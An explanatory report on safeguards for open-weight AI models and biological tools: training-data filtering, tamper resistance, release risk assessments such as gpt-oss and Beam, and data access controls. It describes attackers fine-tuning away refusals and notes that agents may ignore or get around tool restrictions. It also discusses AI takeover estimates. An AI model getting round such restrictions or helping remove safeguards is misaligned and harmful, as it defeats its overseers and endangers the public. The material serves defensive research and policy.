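Refusal training and classifiers try to stop people from using what a model has already learned. Data filtering removes the material before training, so the model never learns it. The most thorough public test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

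Their full filtering process had four steps:

1. The team compiled a list of terms that often appear in documents about potentially dangerous biology.
2. A program searched every training document for those terms. More than 90% of documents contained too few of them to need further checks.
3. A small language model, which had learned from about 198,000 labelled examples, examined the remaining documents. It separated the ones that were really about the unwanted subjects from those that only used some of the same words.
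4. The team deleted the documents that failed this check and trained a new model from scratch on the rest.

The small language model used less than 1% as much computing power as the main training. The team also tried a simpler, stricter version that skipped the third step and deleted every document the term list caught, between 8% and 9% of the total. This version removed a good deal of harmless science.

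O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters each, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The models had the same design and trained on the same amount of text, so differences between them probably came from the filtering. The team tested them on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. On the original multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer would have scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that models could answer from the choices alone, and used a second format in which the model never saw the choices side by side.

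In this second format, the filtered models did about as well as chance. They did not do noticeably worse than the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense or reading. On the ordinary multiple-choice questions, filtering helped less than the best methods that developers apply after training.

The main advantage of filtering was that it was hard to undo. The researchers trained the filtered models further on relevant biology for up to 10,000 steps (small adjustments of the weights) and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), and the models still knew little about the unwanted subjects. Safeguards added after training had typically failed within several hundred steps, and often much sooner, so filtering was more than ten times as resistant. It also survived further training on unrelated text, so a business adapting the model for ordinary work shouldn't restore the knowledge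 by accident.

The likely explanation is that methods applied after training make the knowledge harder to reach but leave most of it in the model. Filtering leaves little to recover, so an attacker has to teach the model the subject from the beginning. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information about the unwanted subjects, expecting this to strengthen the filtering. Instead, it often raised the models' scores on dangerous topics, perhaps because the false documents still made the models more familiar with biology.

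### When a user supplies what the model lacks

A model can use information in a document even if the subject was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave filtered models a scientific abstract containing each answer, and the models did well. Filtering therefore does much less to stop a user who can provide the right document or connect the model to a search tool that can find it.

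O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model adds little for someone who can search for a document, since that person could read it without help. This is more convincing for a biologist than for an untrained person, who might find the right paper but not understand it. A filtered model with good general skills could explain the paper in plain language.

Filtering may still give some protection against a user with internet access. The question tests suggested that models help novices largely by finding the relevant literature, and a model ignorant of a subject may be worse at that. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and that the same may be true of language models. They know of no direct test of this in large models, so it is hard to say how much protection filtering gives.

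Another safeguard, circuit breaking, can fill part of this gap. It changes a finished model so that its internal processing breaks down when a harmful subject comes up. Combined with filtering, circuit breaking made the models much worse at answering from the supplied abstracts. But it was not tamper-resistant, and none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood every combination of attacks.

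### Whether filtering would work on a leading model

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small, handled only text, and performed worse than other open models of similar size. They trained on 550 billion tokens, while leading models train on trillions. A much larger model might work out some of the filtered-out knowledge from harmless material, or learn it from the few documents that a filter missed. Casper and colleagues list both possibilities as open questions.

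Experience with larger models is mixed. According to SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, the organisation gave AI companies lists of dangerous biological topics, which they used to filter the training data of several leading models. But a study by Wallace and others found filtering ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues, who cite that study, suspect that the details of how a company filters matter a great deal. Outsiders can't easily check this because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they chose it.

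Filtering seems to work best for a whole field of technical knowledge. It works less well for narrow scientific topics, and it doesn't reliably stop general behaviour such as producing insults or agreeing to harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise facts appear in only a small share of documents, while a model can pick up rudeness almost anywhere. Biology is therefore a better candidate for filtering than cybersecurity, where attack and defence rely on so much of the same knowledge that removing one could remove the other.

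Biology has the same problem to a lesser degree. A model that knows little about dangerous viruses is less useful to vaccine developers, and open models improve defence most by helping them. For hosted models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider give a filtered model access to a library of sensitive documents only when it is working for a trusted user. An open-weight developer could publish the same filtered model to everyone and offer the library separately to researchers it has checked. Most people would lose very little, since few everyday uses need advanced virology.

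### Where tamper resistance stands in 2026

Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives users' changes to the model. Researchers usually measure it by the number of training steps an attacker needs to restore the unwanted ability. Developers of new methods often report that a model resisted thousands of hostile training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best methods lasted only several hundred steps when other teams tested them. Methods that lasted longer tended to make the model less knowledgeable or less fluent.

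Safeguards are easy to overestimate because their inventors choose which attacks to test. They may try only a few kinds, and a method that resists one kind can fail against another. *TamperBench* (2026) attempts to provide a common test. It tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, and it describes the field as being in a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation. A shared test makes results comparable, though developers may learn to pass it without making their models safer.

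Even the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* are a modest barrier. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training data may be harder to get. The harmless biology material they used and related test questions together cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would require rarer expertise. But they don't know how much of such material an attacker would need.

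Better AI could make safeguards even easier to defeat. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that AI agents can increasingly do the engineering needed to defeat a safeguard, so an attacker will need money more than skill. If so, a safeguard that is adequate at release could become inadequate while the model is still useful. The post doesn't measure this effect, but developers would need to plan for it before release because they can't strengthen the copies that people already have.

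Untrained people don't have to defeat a safeguard themselves, because they can download a model that someone else has altered. A safeguard that stops 99% of users from tampering may therefore protect the public only until someone in the remaining 1% succeeds and shares the result. Filtering the training data has the same weakness, since someone with expert knowledge and suitable data could retrain the model, but probably far fewer people can do that.

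Similar work has begun on biological design models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a way to lock the weights of models trained on genomes, so that standard further training recovers less of a restricted ability to work with viruses. The locked model otherwise behaves as before. Locking makes recovery harder but not impossible, and Casper and colleagues think no safeguard in published weights can do more. Guerra doubts that anyone will ever build a fully tamper-resistant model. She would instead combine imperfect safeguards with obstacles at later stages, such as obtaining materials.

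### Keeping some control outside the download

Some proposals avoid the problem by releasing only part of the model. Casper and colleagues discuss splitting a model so that part runs on the user's computer and part stays on the developer's server, where the developer could still end access. The two parts have to communicate constantly, which slows the model down, and researchers don't know how large the withheld part must be to stop someone from reconstructing it.

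A developer might also encrypt the weights so that the model works only with the developer's cooperation, but current methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*. Tying a model to approved hardware would require special equipment that many users don't have. Both methods could help during a trial period before release, but they leave users dependent on the developer, which removes much of the appeal of open weights.

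Watermarks, identifying marks hidden in a model's weights or behaviour, can last after publication. Combined with methods for identifying which model another was derived from, they could help investigators trace an altered model, but they would not stop anyone from using it.

A developer has full control of a model only until it publishes the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai announced it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company planned to test and strengthen the model's safeguards in that time. Two weeks is enough for question tests and some attempts at tampering, but not for repeating the laboratory trial with novices, in which the bench work alone took eight weeks, or for filtering the training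 data, which would have meant retraining the model from scratch.

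## How developers decide whether a model is safe to publish

A developer has to judge a model's danger before publishing its weights, because it can't recall the model later. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that developers make this judgement alone and without a shared standard. Many analyses of releases rely on marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what people can already do. A developer using this approach argues that its model would add little, which is much easier to defend than the claim that the model is harmless.

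### Harm with and without the release

The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm if the developer publishes the model minus the expected harm if it does not. Expected harm is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability.

Suppose five groups a year attempt an attack that would kill 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of success. The expected harm is 50 deaths a year. If a new open model raises each group's chance to 3%, the expected harm rises to 150 deaths, so the marginal risk is 100 deaths a year. But if the attackers could already reach 2.5% with a hosted model, the release adds only 25. The same model's marginal risk therefore depends heavily on the baseline, meaning what the analyst assumes attackers could do without the release.

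The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness this way. The result can also be below zero, since a release that helps defenders enough would reduce expected harm.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out what an honest assessment has to include:

1. The threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would misuse the model.
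2. The risk that already exists without open models.
3. The defences that already exist, both technical and legal.
4. Evidence that open models add to the risk, given what attackers and defenders can already do.
5. How easily people could build new defences, including with the help of open models.
6. The uncertainties and assumptions behind the conclusion.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against this list and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that none of the six was enough by itself to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not conclude that the six were wrong. In biology, for example, researchers had shown that open models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but people could already find such information on the internet.

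The method doesn't always support release. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low, because attackers had long had such tools and defenders could use AI too. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, because open image generators had made these much easier for non-experts to produce and good defences seemed hard to build.

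Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. Critics of open release can still use the list, since it also requires open developers to state their assumptions. But Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the list is not a complete guide to release decisions. It includes no way to weigh risks against benefits, cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of, and doesn't make developers and platforms coordinate.

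The list also leaves open whether developers must prove a model safe before publishing it or can publish it unless someone proves it harmful. Developers can therefore make opposite decisions from the same evidence. Some may feel free to publish a model if nobody can show that it adds to the risk. Anthropic and OpenAI were more cautious with their hosted models in 2025, when they tightened safeguards without proof of danger.

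### What OpenAI tested before it released gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, after delaying the release in July for more safety testing. Other developers had usually estimated an open-weight model's danger by how often the finished version refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered this inadequate because determined attackers can alter a model once they have its weights.

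Before releasing gpt-oss, the OpenAI team therefore altered a copy, which it kept private, so that it no longer refused requests and was as capable in biology and cybersecurity as the team could make it. The team had in mind an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The test is also relevant to untrained people, because they could download a model that such an attacker had altered.

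The team compared the altered model with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse harmful requests, and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. SecureBio helped run a separate set of biology tests.

| Compared with | Tests | How the altered gpt-oss did |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Four used by OpenAI | One point ahead on one, behind on the other three |
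| o3 | Four from SecureBio | About level on average |
| Three open-weight models | Four used by OpenAI | Generally the strongest, though often by little or nothing |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access | Four from SecureBio | Ahead by about 3–5 points |

OpenAI had previously judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold for biology, so the comparison with o3 tested how dangerous gpt-oss was in absolute terms, while the comparison with the open models tested the marginal risk of releasing it. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capability already public, but would not substantially advance it. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, these findings contributed to the decision to publish.

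Testing an altered model was an improvement, because it is closer to what a serious attacker would use. But the team did not alter the other open models in the same way. Those models would probably have scored higher if the team had, so the study may overstate how much gpt-oss added. The study may also underestimate what gpt-oss can do, since the team acknowledged that more varied data or better tools might have made the altered version more capable. All of the biology tests measured only what the model could answer, so they did not show what a person could do with the answers.

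Özcan and colleagues call OpenAI's approach sensible but criticise it for relying on "a moving target" and the company's own rules, without external oversight. Outsiders had some influence through SecureBio's involvement and feedback on the study from METR and others, but OpenAI still made the decision. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations, so OpenAI's caution could affect only what attackers could download from OpenAI.

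### Why Reflection rated Beam's risk as "Limited"

The American company Reflection published Beam, its first open-weight model, in November 2026. A few months earlier, MacCarthy (2026) had reported in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the US government's voluntary safety review apparently excluded open-weight models, including Reflection's. Reflection's own assessment was therefore especially important.

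The company rated Beam "Limited" for both biological and chemical weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* defines this rating as no material shift in the balance between attackers and defenders, and no material expansion of the threats, relative to comparable open-weight models. The rating therefore measures marginal risk, so a dangerous model could still receive it if equally dangerous models were already public.

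Reflection compared Beam with twelve other open-weight models on four tests of biological knowledge. On at least some of the tests, the specialists who provided the expert scores answered only questions that matched their expertise.

| Test | Beam | Expert reference | Highest score | Beam's rank among 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work with human pathogens | 61% | 31% | 61% (Beam) | 1st |
| Virology, text questions only | 52% | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | Joint 3rd |
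| Molecular biology | 48.5% | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 8th |
| Advanced research problems | 37.9% | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 8th |

Beam scored highest on the pathogen test, which focuses on organisms that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use as weapons. Its lead is too small to matter, since the test has 100 questions and four other models scored within one percentage point of it. All 13 models beat the expert reference. These results support Reflection's claim that Beam added little to what was already available. They also show that this baseline had become very high, since anyone could already download several models that answer such questions about twice as well as a typical specialist.

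Reflection also ran a small trial with 20 people who had no science or engineering background and no more than an undergraduate education. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan for producing a dangerous virus, relying only on the model they were given. Nobody did any laboratory work. An expert scored the plans on 14 points. The outside specialists who designed the scoring left out several important points so that the list would not help an attacker.

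The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, so the median was zero in both groups. One Kimi user scored 56, and without this person the Kimi average would have been about 1.1.

Reflection acknowledged that the sample was small, that one outlier dominated the result and that the difference was not statistically significant, but it still concluded that neither model materially helps novices with biological weapons. The trial can't support such a broad conclusion. It had no comparison group using only the internet, so nobody can tell how much either model helped. A few high scores among many zeros are also what we would expect if a model greatly helps a small minority of people. If one in ten Beam users could do as well as the best Kimi user, a sample of ten would include no such users about 35% of the time.

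There is even less evidence for the chemical rating. On a multiple-choice test of 408 questions about chemistry relevant to weapons, Beam scored 62.4%, near the bottom of a range from 58.6% to 78.2%. Reflection also cites an outside assessment, but it describes no trial with people for chemical weapons.

Beam refuses more dangerous biology requests than most open models. In one test, it declined 64.6% of the high-risk requests, compared with 77.1% for Meta's Muse Glimmer and at most 35.9% for ten of the other eleven models. These refusals are useful when someone runs Beam unaltered, but users can remove them. In its account of its biological tests, Reflection does not mention a version with the refusals removed, although OpenAI had tested such a version of gpt-oss more than a year earlier.

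Data filtering would have been harder to undo. Reflection filtered Beam's training data for sexual content and personal information, among other things, but says filtering aimed at individual harms is still to come. It therefore released Beam without filtering designed to remove knowledge about weapons.

### How few developers test for what users can change

OpenAI and Reflection at least published enough for outsiders to find the weaknesses in their reasoning. In a May 2026 RAND review, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that developers mostly use evaluation methods designed for closed models, which overlook risks specific to open weights. They proposed four standards for evaluating open-weight models and applied them to 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards,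 and most met none.

RAND proposed these standards itself, so a developer that missed them had not necessarily broken a rule it had accepted. Some companies may also test more than they publish. But disagreement over details can't easily explain why most model families met none of the four standards, and users can't rely on test results that haven't been published.

Developers also assume different attackers, so their results are difficult to compare. OpenAI assumed a skilled group with a large budget, while Reflection recruited beginners and gave them an afternoon. Both choices are valid, but a model could pass one test and fail the other. Zhang proposes that developers use his six attributes, such as skill and money, to describe the attacker before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan before they see the results. This would prevent a company from choosing afterwards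 whichever attacker made its model look safest.

The original developer's tests may not apply to the altered versions that other people upload. Casper and colleagues describe evaluating thousands of these versions as an unsolved problem. Hosting platforms struggle to find even the ones that break their existing rules, and testing how each model behaves after tampering takes a lot of computing power. A careful decision about the original release therefore covers only a small part of what people will eventually download.

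### How ten acceptable releases can add up to a large risk

The main objection to judging models by marginal risk is that each release can raise the baseline for the next. If an attacker has a 1% chance of success today, and developers may publish any model that adds no more than two percentage points, ten releases could raise that chance to 21% without any developer breaking the rule. If five groups a year each attempted an attack that would kill 1,000 people, the expected number of deaths would rise from 50 to 1,050 a year.

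Each release may look less important than the one before. In the example, the first release triples the attacker's chance of success, while the tenth raises it from 19% to 21%, or by about a tenth. A developer that judges releases by proportional increase would find the later ones easier to justify, although each adds as many expected deaths as the first.

Developers' baselines have already shifted in a similar way. OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly by comparing it with three open models that were public in 2025. About fifteen months later, Reflection included gpt-oss among the twelve models it used as the baseline for Beam. The next developer can add Beam to the list. This does not prove that the real danger has risen as it does in the example, but a comparison with the latest open models would not reveal such a rise.

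Wallace and colleagues warned in their own study that a series of open releases could push capabilities to dangerous levels without any single large step, and advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. One way is to keep the baseline fixed. In the example, a rule that allowed a total increase of five points over the original 1% would have stopped the third release, which takes the attacker's chance to 7%. Another way is to set a ceiling that no open model may cross, whatever else is available.

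Both rules require measuring an attacker's chance of success, which nobody can do accurately. The laboratory trial with 153 novices could not distinguish a doubling of success from no effect. A trial of that size would not detect an increase of two percentage points, so ten developers could each honestly report finding no added risk.

### When similar models are already public

Developers can reply that withholding one model achieves very little if others are just as capable. If Reflection withheld Beam, an attacker could download Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 instead. The expected harm would be almost the same, but people who would have used Beam for good purposes couldn't. Using a fixed baseline could also penalize a newcomer for risks that its competitors created, while leaving those competitors' models in circulation.

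This is a good argument for publishing a model that really is equivalent to something already public. The first developer to reach that level could not have used it. It also does not justify publishing a model because somebody else might publish a similar one next month, an excuse that Shevlane and Dafoe rejected.

Two models with equal test scores may not be equally useful to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that models may differ in how easily people can run or adapt them and how often they make things up. Reflection advertises that Beam needs three to four times less computing power to run than many models of its class. This helps ordinary users but could also give more people access to the same knowledge, which a comparison of test scores would miss. However, a model of Beam's size still needs far more than a laptop.

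A developer that judges a new model's risks by comparing it with existing models should judge its benefits the same way, which weakens the case for publishing. If attackers gain almost nothing because equivalent models exist, scientists and businesses already have most of what the new model could give them. Some benefits remain, such as lower costs, more competition and less dependence on a few suppliers.

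### Why the most optimistic developer decides

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a related problem, which they call the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone. Each person judges in good faith whether the action would do more good than harm, but some will judge wrongly. The action goes ahead if even one person overestimates its value enough, so the most optimistic person in effect decides for the whole group.

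Suppose twelve developers each have a model that would do more harm than good if published, and each independently has a 10% chance of publishing it by mistake. The chance that all twelve hold back is 0.9^12, or about 28%, so there is a 72% chance that at least one of them publishes. To reduce that to 10%, each developer's chance of making the mistake would have to fall to about 0.9%.

The calculation assumes that the developers make mistakes independently, but they read the same research and often use the same tests. They will therefore tend to be right or wrong together, which brings the combined chance closer to 10%. Sharing evidence partly helps for this reason, although a flawed test that they all trust could lead them all to make the same mistake.

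Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that when several people could each act alone, each should be more reluctant to act than their own judgement would make them. They could, for example, discuss the decision with one another or accept the majority's view. Hesitating often does little harm, because if publishing is a good idea, another developer will probably do it. But if everyone defers to everyone else, nobody may publish a model that would have done a lot of good.

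Competing companies have little reason to withhold a model's weights voluntarily. A developer that does so loses users to one that doesn't, and can't be sure that its restraint will prevent anything. Governments could make the decision for all of them, but Zhang notes that there is no clear procedure for deciding when to withhold weights, even though official bodies recognise this as one of the strongest possible safeguards.

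### Greenblatt's case for accepting some deaths

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt avoided the moving baseline by considering dangerous open models as a class. Writing shortly after Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, he compared a world where people could download models that significantly helped amateurs make biological weapons with one where such models were available only in well-protected hosted form.

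Greenblatt estimates that such open models would cause about 100,000 additional deaths a year on average, though the figure is very uncertain. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. He puts the death toll of covid-19 at about 30 million and thinks the models would raise the annual chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total requires an increase of about 0.3 points or some even deadlier outbreaks.

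He values the damage at between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year, and doubts that the ordinary benefits of publishing the weights are that large. On this basis alone, he thinks the releases would do more harm than good. But he is much more worried about people losing control of far more powerful future AI systems. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of people on average. Open weights could reduce this risk by letting researchers outside the companies study advanced models and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. He concludes that this benefit probably outweighs the loss of life from the releases.

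The conclusion depends on a very large death toll. Twenty per cent of the world's population of about eight billion is 1.6 billion people. Preventing one in 16,000 of those deaths would save 100,000 lives, enough to offset a year of Greenblatt's estimated harm. Nobody can measure such a small effect on such an uncertain future event. Greenblatt also accepts that open weights could make matters worse by helping researchers build more powerful AI faster, and an equally small effect in that direction would reverse his conclusion.

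In a reply to the essay, a reader questioned whether safety researchers need the largest open models. The reader found little evidence that researchers were using the full DeepSeek models and thought they mostly used much smaller ones. If so, developers could publish only small models and keep most of the research benefit, at least until small models became dangerous too. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was quite uncertain but predicted that researchers would increasingly use somewhat larger models. He also wrote that open weights would be substantially less valuable if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. Such access could therefore remove much of the reason for accepting the deaths.

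Greenblatt does not recommend that companies publish such models. He says publishing them would be "a unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, made the decision. He advises people whose main concern is loss of control neither to campaign for these releases nor to claim that the releases do more harm than good.

He expects open release to become harmful on balance when models can greatly speed up AI research (perhaps making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast) or can copy themselves and survive without human help. He is less sure about models that can significantly speed up the development of new biological weapons, but thinks the same is probably true of them. He thinks keeping weights private matters most for these models, rather than for the first ones that help amateurs with known weapons.

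He considers it unacceptable to publish even those earlier models without seriously testing for biological risks and trying to reduce them. He wants developers to at least remove virology from the training data, which he guesses might cut the risk by half or two-thirds. Beam did not have this filtering, although Reflection's own tests had put it ahead of twelve other open models in knowledge of human pathogens.

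## Sharing datasets, code and biological design models

Biological design models learn from biological data instead of the text used to train language models. Universities build most of the publicly documented ones and often publish the code and data, as they would for any other research. A university group may have nobody who works on security and no money to check who uses its model.

### How a design model differs from a chatbot

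Unlike a chatbot, a design model takes technical input, such as the part of a protein that a drug should attach to, and returns a prediction or a new sequence. The user has to pick the right tool, prepare the input, often write some code, and interpret the result. The result is a file, so somebody still has to make the molecule and test it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes two dangers. AI can lower the barriers to entry, so more people can use existing biological capabilities. It can also raise the ceiling of harm, so skilled people can do things nobody could do before. The main concern with chatbots is that they lower barriers, while the main concern with design models is that they raise the ceiling. An expert might use a design model to find a sequence they would never have found by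 hand, but a novice would probably not know what to do with it.

Predicting a protein's shape, designing a working protein, writing a whole genome, building a living organism from that genome and making the organism dangerous are separate achievements. Researchers have used the genome models Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the viruses worked in the laboratory. But according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that scientists then made and tested.

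Most biological design models are small. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* puts the typical size at between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, and finds that progress depends more on good data than on computing power. Withholding the weights of such a model may therefore be less effective than withholding those of a leading language model, which few people could afford to retrain from its code and data. A small biological model is much cheaper to train, so a competent group with the code and data may be able to rebuild it.

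### What changes when an agent runs the tools

General AI agents can now do some of the work that used to require an expert, such as suggesting a suitable tool, converting a request into the right input and explaining the output. The Frontier Model Forum cites RAND tests in which agents completed the first steps of choosing and operating several biological tools. The Forum expects agents to coordinate longer sequences of work soon.

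*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes two more advanced examples. CRISPR-GPT, a group of language-model agents that plans gene-editing experiments, helped junior researchers edit genes successfully. On ABC-Bench, a test of computer tasks relevant to biosecurity, every agent did better than the median expert. In three follow-up experiments, a laboratory robot assembled DNA correctly by following instructions written by an OpenAI model.

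These results show that agents are making it easier for beginners to produce a finished design, but they are much weaker evidence that agents help beginners turn a design into a working organism. The junior researchers already worked in laboratories, and the robot needed people to buy it, set it up and supply it. In the trial with 153 novices, most people failed at the lab work, and a better design would not have helped them. A novice also cannot tell a good design from a bad one without testing it.

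Automated laboratories that accept orders online could weaken this barrier, since the customer would not need to do the physical work. But the laboratory would see the order and could refuse it.

Agents also make it harder to protect a tool by building restrictions into it. The Frontier Model Forum cites experimental work suggesting that agents may ignore or get around such restrictions, so whoever runs the agent or hosts the tool needs controls as well. It also warns that agents may be able to reproduce part of a restricted tool from published papers and open software. If so, the delay gained by withholding a tool will shrink as agents improve.

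### How many open tools have safeguards

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) surveyed biological AI tools for their Global Risk Index in 2025. They found 1,107 tools from 76 countries and selected 57 of the most advanced for detailed assessment. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 of these "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning in need of a closer look. The other 29 caused less concern. Because the team chose advanced tools, the proportion rated Red would probably be lower among all 1,107.

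The assessors found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how accessible it was, and 61.5% of the tools they considered potentially dangerous were fully open. This suggests that developers rarely took misuse into account when they decided what to publish.

Epoch AI counted safeguards across a broader group of 1,196 biological models, nearly all released since September 2024. The group included leading language models because biologists use them too.

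| What Epoch AI looked for | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Any documented safeguard, all models | 3.2% |
| Any documented safeguard, leading language models | 95% |
| Any documented safeguard, all other models | 1.4% |
| A documented risk assessment before release | 2.5% |
| Public code for running the model | 58% |
| Public training data | 46% |
| Public weights | 23% |
| Access only through an API | 3.8% |

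An earlier Epoch count gave a similar result. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) found safeguards in fewer than 3% of more than 360 models.

The 3.2% may be slightly too low. A language model extracted most of the information from papers, and Epoch's staff checked every safeguard it found, but this would not catch any it missed. The figure is also a weak measure of danger on its own, because many of the biological models do harmless work and need no safeguard. The 13 Red tools are a better guide to where safeguards are missing, and there are few enough for developers and funders to deal with individually.

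Epoch and RAND both limit access to their survey findings. Epoch removed the details of safeguards from its public database and gives them to people with a legitimate reason to ask. RAND plans to publish summaries on a public website and keep detailed assessments for trusted government users. A complete public list of dangerous, unprotected tools would help developers fix them, but it would also help anyone trying to find such a tool.

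### Three teams that held something back

In 2022 the drug-discovery researcher Fabio Urbina and colleagues warned that a model built to find medicines could also find poisons. Within hours, their model had generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, including known agents and new ones. They withheld the list of molecules but published the general idea, which might be more useful than the list to another chemist with similar software. They had a good reason to publish it, since other drug developers could not guard against a danger they had never considered. An untrained reader would have gained little even with the list, because the molecules were only predictions and somebody would still have had to make them.

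The developers of Evo 2 instead excluded viruses known to infect humans from its training data. The model learned from about nine trillion DNA base pairs (the units of genetic code) from all domains of life. The exclusion meant that everyone could have the same model without user checks, but it made the model less useful to scientists who study those viruses. Later research found that further training could partly undo the exclusion.

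Microsoft's 2025 study, published in *Science*, tested whether the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders would recognise dangerous sequences after AI tools had altered them. Scientists needed enough detail to judge the study, and suppliers needed to know what to fix, but some of the data and tools could have helped someone get past the checks. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes how Microsoft therefore published the study and arranged tiered access to the sensitive material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS).

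Of these three choices, Microsoft's best preserved the value of the withheld material, because the people who most needed it could still apply for it. But somebody must process applications for as long as the material remains sensitive. Carter and Butchello interviewed a small organisation that was considering a similar arrangement for its own screening research and expected to need staff time for each applicant, and perhaps to pay lawyers to write the agreements and check export rules.

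### Grading data by what a model could learn from it

The data excluded from Evo 2's training is still public, which weakens the safeguard. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Axios, in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), that other people can fine-tune a published model on data its developer excluded. She added that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data is dangerous, so some make their best guess.

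In *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, 2026), Pannu, the law professor Doni Bloomfield and colleagues proposed sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4, according to how much the data could help a model gain dangerous abilities. The levels are named after the biosafety levels that laboratories use. Most data would remain open, and each higher level would add controls to those of the level below.

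The levels depend on what a model could learn from the data, not just on which organism the data describes. A list of dangerous organisms would be easier to apply, but it would restrict harmless facts about a feared virus and miss revealing measurements of an obscure one. However, setting the levels this way requires somebody to predict what future models could learn from each dataset. According to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026), Pannu told Axios that people have repeatedly failed to predict AI's progress. She and her colleagues therefore want governments to reassess the restrictions regularly.

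One proposal would restrict a narrow band of new data. This is realistic, since nobody can recall sequences that thousands of laboratories have already copied, and new measurements often take expensive experiments that few groups can perform. But outbreaks also produce new data, which other scientists need quickly. A March 2026 post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?*, raises this problem. Vaccine developers could start work in January 2020 because the coronavirus genome was public. Such a scheme would need an emergency procedure tested before the next outbreak, because even a careful review could be harmful if it took three weeks.

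More than 100 researchers had endorsed controls on data at a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on safety rules for altering DNA. The levels are not yet a working system, and in September 2026 *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still described them as a proposal.

### How managed access works, step by step

Human genome data is the usual precedent for controlling access to biological data. A person's genome can identify them and reveal their risk of disease, so researchers must apply for access to many of the large collections. At dbGaP, the main US government archive, a scientist describes the planned research and an official at the scientist's institution signs the application. A committee then decides whether the project fits what the participants agreed to. Geneticists have worked under such rules for years and still made many discoveries,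 so controlled access can coexist with good science.

The comparison has limits because biosecurity rules have to deal with the rare person who lies in order to kill, as well as the careless or curious researchers who are the main concern of privacy rules. A genome committee can also check a project against a consent form, but a biosecurity reviewer has no equivalent document.

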